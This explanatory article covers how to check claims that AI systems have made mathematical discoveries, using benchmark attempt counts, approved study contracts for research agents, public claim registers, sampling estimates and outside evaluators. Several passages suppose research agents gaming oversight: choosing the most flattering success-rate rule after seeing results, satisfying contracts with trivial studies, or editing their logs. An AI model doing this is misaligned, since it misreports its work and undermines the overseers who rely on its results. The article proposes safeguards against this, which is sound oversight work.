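The summit also called for connected, curated repositories and for new places to publish AI-generated results. Its participants insisted that authors collectively understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, regardless of what a formal proof or an AI reviewer has checked. For larger groups, they suggested listing who did the analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. This rule requires someone who can answer questions about a paper, and AGMAI expects that there will be no such person for results that nobody yet understands.

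### Counting attempts before they begin

A project can't leave out its failures if someone else has already published the list of problems. Epoch AI published such a list with FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra officially solved two of 68 problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, chose the unsolved problems for their significance and difficulty.

Epoch AI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, giving each one attempt per problem with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models could use an offline collection of papers and tools such as a computer algebra system, but not the internet. An answer counted only if it was a Lean proof or disproof that passed Comparator, the strict checking tool. The four models other than Astra solved none of the problems.

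Epoch AI reported its later, better-funded attempts with Astra separately, so the official score stayed at two.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, every time. Every success on the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the official budget would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. Overall, the model succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%.

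No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent about $10,000 per solved problem in the official run and about $44,000 per solved problem over all the attempts.

This design largely prevents people from choosing results after the fact, but it limits what the score means. A model might find a correct proof and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Bloom's selection is also subjective. Epoch AI used AI to formalise 18 of the 68 problem statements, and those 18 had passed only an initial internal review when it announced the benchmark, so it had not yet fully confirmed that they matched the original problems. Later models may also have seen published solutions during training, in which case Epoch AI could compare models on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

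### Plans that the agent can't change

Most research doesn't come with a ready-made list of 68 questions. For such work, Waks and Glocker propose study contracts, which record what a research agent is supposed to do before it runs anything. They write an approved contract as:

*C* = (*Q*, *D*, *A*, *M*, *R*, *O*, *H*, Π)

*Q* is the question and the scope of the intended claim, *D* the data, *A* the methods under comparison, and *M* the metrics and decision rules. *R* lists the expected runs, *O* describes the evidence each claim will need, and *H* records who approved the plan. Π lists the changes the agent may make along the way.

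A person approves the contract, and the system stores a digest of it, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone edits the contract afterwards, the digest no longer matches and the approval lapses. The agent can propose a new version but can't approve it.

The list of expected runs sets the denominator of the success rate. Suppose a plan lists 24 robot runs, of which 20 finish and 15 succeed. The success rate is 75% if the agent counts only finished runs, 62.5% if it counts the four unfinished runs as failures, and 79% if it counts them as successes. The contract must specify in advance how to treat unfinished runs, because otherwise the agent could pick the most flattering rule after seeing the results. The agent may retry a crashed run, but the retry is another attempt at the same run and doesn't add a 25th.

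A fixed plan could make agents less useful, since good researchers change their plans when they learn something. Waks and Glocker propose fixing the permitted kinds of change instead of every step. For instance, an agent might stop a hopeless method early under a rule that people had approved. If it goes beyond the contract, it must get new approval or label the work exploratory and make a weaker claim. Waks and Glocker have built only part of this, and general enforcement of such rules has been designed but not built.

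They tested a simple program on the same eight pairs of study packages that they had given to model reviewers. It blocked all eight faulty packages and passed all eight clean ones. But the program had the approved plan and a rule written for the particular fault, which the model reviewers did not have, so the test doesn't show that the program was the better checker.

As with audits, agents might learn to satisfy the contract with little effort, in this case by proposing trivial studies. Waks and Glocker suggest testing for this by giving agents a fixed, demanding task and measuring scientific usefulness separately.

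### Keeping a claim register

A plan sets out what a project will attempt, but the status of its results may still change years later. A claim register is a dated public list of claims and their current status. Every entry needs the claim's exact wording, the date, the evidence, the status and each later change, with the reason for it and the name of whoever made it. Without the exact wording, a producer can narrow a claim unnoticed.

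An invented claim about knots shows how an entry might develop.

| Date | What happened | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | A company claims that its model proved that "every knot in family F can be untied in three moves". It releases a paper and a Lean file. | Unchecked |
| 8 March | An outsider compiles the Lean file successfully. | Formal proof accepted, statement match unchecked |
| 20 March | A specialist finds that the Lean theorem covers only alternating knots, and that the paper's argument for the others has a gap. | Not proven as worded |
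| 22 March | The company withdraws the claim and adds a new one about alternating knots, which the specialist confirms. | Original withdrawn, new claim verified |
| 4 May | A reader finds the narrower theorem in a 1994 paper. | New claim verified but already known |

The original claim stays in the register after it is withdrawn. Otherwise, a project could erase its mistakes from its counts of both errors and claims. The total can easily change, as in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, which lists 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's October catalogue, the original 722 minus the three withdrawn.

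The register also records correctness and novelty separately. In the example, the reader's discovery shows that the company's model wasn't the first to prove the narrower theorem, but it doesn't make the theorem false.

### How many of the claims are right

Suppose a register contains 100 claims, of which outsiders have verified 42 and refuted one. Nobody has settled the other 57. If the checks are sound, the share of correct claims must lie between two limits:

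42 / 100 = 42% and (100 − 1) / 100 = 99%

The 57 unchecked claims might all be wrong or all be right, so the share of correct claims could be anywhere from 42% to 99%. A newspaper that reported only the low figure would be treating unchecked claims as false, and a company that reported only the high figure would be treating them as true. If outsiders verified another 30 claims and refuted two more, the range would narrow to between 72% and 97%.

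The lower limit also depends on whether a Lean proof without a confirmed statement match counts as a check.

Readers can learn much more by checking a random sample. Suppose they pick 60 claims at random from a batch of 1,000 and find that six are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the sample could be unusually good or bad by chance. If the true rate were 20.5%, only about one sample in 40 would contain six or fewer wrong claims, and six or more would be about as rare if the true rate were 3.8%. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 4% to 20%, or 40 to 200 wrong claims in the batch.

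That range accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. If the readers miss one error in five, the six they found suggest that the sample contains seven or eight. The sample must also be random, because a company that picks 60 papers for review can choose the ones it is most confident in.

### What withdrawals leave out

Counting withdrawals is easy, but it can greatly understate the number of errors. Suppose 40 of 400 papers are wrong. Readers check 50 of the 400, including five of the wrong ones, and find four of those. The producer repairs three and withdraws one. The withdrawal rate is 0.25%, although 10% of the papers were wrong.

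A register that recorded only withdrawals would miss most of the known flaws in the October manuscripts, because OpenAI repaired far more proofs than it withdrew.

Specialists check claims about famous problems first. They may know within weeks whether a claimed proof of a major conjecture has a serious gap, while a technical lemma in a small field may wait years to be checked. The famous claims may not be representative. They may be wrong more often because the problems are harder, or less often because the producer checked them more carefully before the announcement. A register should therefore record which papers people examined and why, including those in which they found nothing wrong.

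Older batches of claims look worse because people have had longer to find their errors. If one laboratory releases 100 claims on 1 August and another releases 100 on 1 November, people will have had three more months to check the first batch.

| | August batch | November batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors found by 1 December | 8 | 4 |
| Errors found in the first 30 days | 2 | 4 |
| Claims examined in the first 30 days | 40 | 80 |
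| Errors per claim examined in the first 30 days | 5% | 5% |

The August batch seems twice as bad as the November batch on 1 December, but the November batch seems twice as bad when both are compared at the same age. This second difference arises only because people examined twice as many of the November batch's claims. The last row gives the fairest comparison, provided that readers chose the papers in a similar way and examined them equally carefully.

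### Existing records

The history file in OpenAI's mathematics repository resembles a register in some ways. OpenAI keeps the old versions of its papers, so outsiders can compare the wording of a claim before and after a correction. But the company decides which criticisms lead to a change, and GitHub allows a repository's owner to rewrite or delete its history. Outsiders can save dated copies in case that happens, but the copies won't include information that OpenAI never put in the repository, such as the names of the problems that the model failed to solve.

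Retraction Watch, a news site and database about withdrawn research, is independent of the people whose papers it covers, and it reported OpenAI's three withdrawals the day after they happened. But its database contains only failures. It doesn't record how many comparable papers people have examined and found sound, or how many nobody has read. Readers can therefore use it to check whether a particular paper has been in trouble, but not to calculate a laboratory's error rate.

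The community page of AI contributions to Erdős problems handles novelty better than either, but it doesn't count failed attempts. FrontierMath Erdős counts them, but only from its own runs on its 68 problems.

Combining these approaches would be fairly simple. An independent repository could give each claim a permanent number, import corrections from the producer, and let outsiders add checks that the producer can't remove. AGMAI has proposed much of this, including recorded changes and comments on papers. Somebody would still have to decide when a comment is strong enough to change a claim's status. An anonymous complaint shouldn't be enough to mark a theorem false, but the authors shouldn't be able to veto a change either.

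### Evaluators inside laboratories

Public records don't cover work that a laboratory keeps private. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

These pledges were meant to make AI development safer, and they don't specifically require anyone to check scientific discoveries. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic shows what close access can look like.

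To check a discovery claim, an evaluator would need the full list of attempted problems, including the failures, and the original prompts and logs. The evaluator should be able to choose which records to examine, because a sample picked by the laboratory could leave out the same failures as its announcement. The logs would also need to come from a system that neither the agents nor the staff who announced the result could edit.

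Access to the model would help too. An evaluator could test OpenAI's account of its October papers by selecting 30 at random and rerunning their original prompts. The evaluator would have to rerun many problems and compare the overall success rate with the laboratory's records, because a failed rerun wouldn't prove the account false. On two of Epoch AI's problems, for example, Astra succeeded in one of three attempts, and a model with that success rate would fail twice in a row 44% of the time.

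Settling disputes over credit would require searching training data and user records, which may contain confidential work by people outside the laboratory. An evaluator could look for a particular draft and report whether it was there without publishing it. Not finding the draft would be weaker evidence than finding it, because the same idea might appear in different words.

None of this would be much use if the laboratory controlled the conclusions. A laboratory has good reasons to remove security details or private user data from a report. But publishing the number of problems attempted and the share that failed reveals much less about how a model works, so a laboratory would need a specific reason to withhold those figures.

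### Delay, expert time and secrecy

The medallists wanted more time before an announcement, while AGMAI asked for significant results to appear as soon as possible. Both positions are reasonable, because withholding a correct proof may leave other people working for months on a solved problem, and publishing a wrong one makes specialists spend time finding the error. A register makes early release less harmful because the producer can publish immediately and mark the claim as unchecked, but the producer still has to word the headline just as cautiously.

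Checking papers takes a lot of expert time. If two specialists each spend two days on a paper, a random sample of 60 takes 240 working days, or about a year's work for one person. Checking all 372 of OpenAI's October problems at that rate would take more than six years, even with only one paper per problem. Sampling takes much less time and estimates the error rate, but it misses most of the errors, so anyone who wants to use a particular theorem still needs to know whether it is correct.

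Money would help only if enough experts were willing to check claims. The Indian Express reports that the Association for Human Mathematics has about 750 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. Payments through nonprofit institutions might persuade other mathematicians who dislike working for an AI laboratory directly. Volunteers will presumably keep checking the famous claims for free, so it would make sense to spend the money on a random sample of claims and on obscure results that other papers rely on.

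A laboratory that doesn't want rivals to know which problems it is attempting could publish only a digest of its list before starting, then publish the list with the results. Changing any problem would change the digest, so the laboratory couldn't remove the problems its model failed to solve without being noticed. It could still publish digests of ten lists and later reveal only the list on which its model did best. To prevent this, the independent repository would have to record every digest and require the laboratory to reveal every list by a fixed date.
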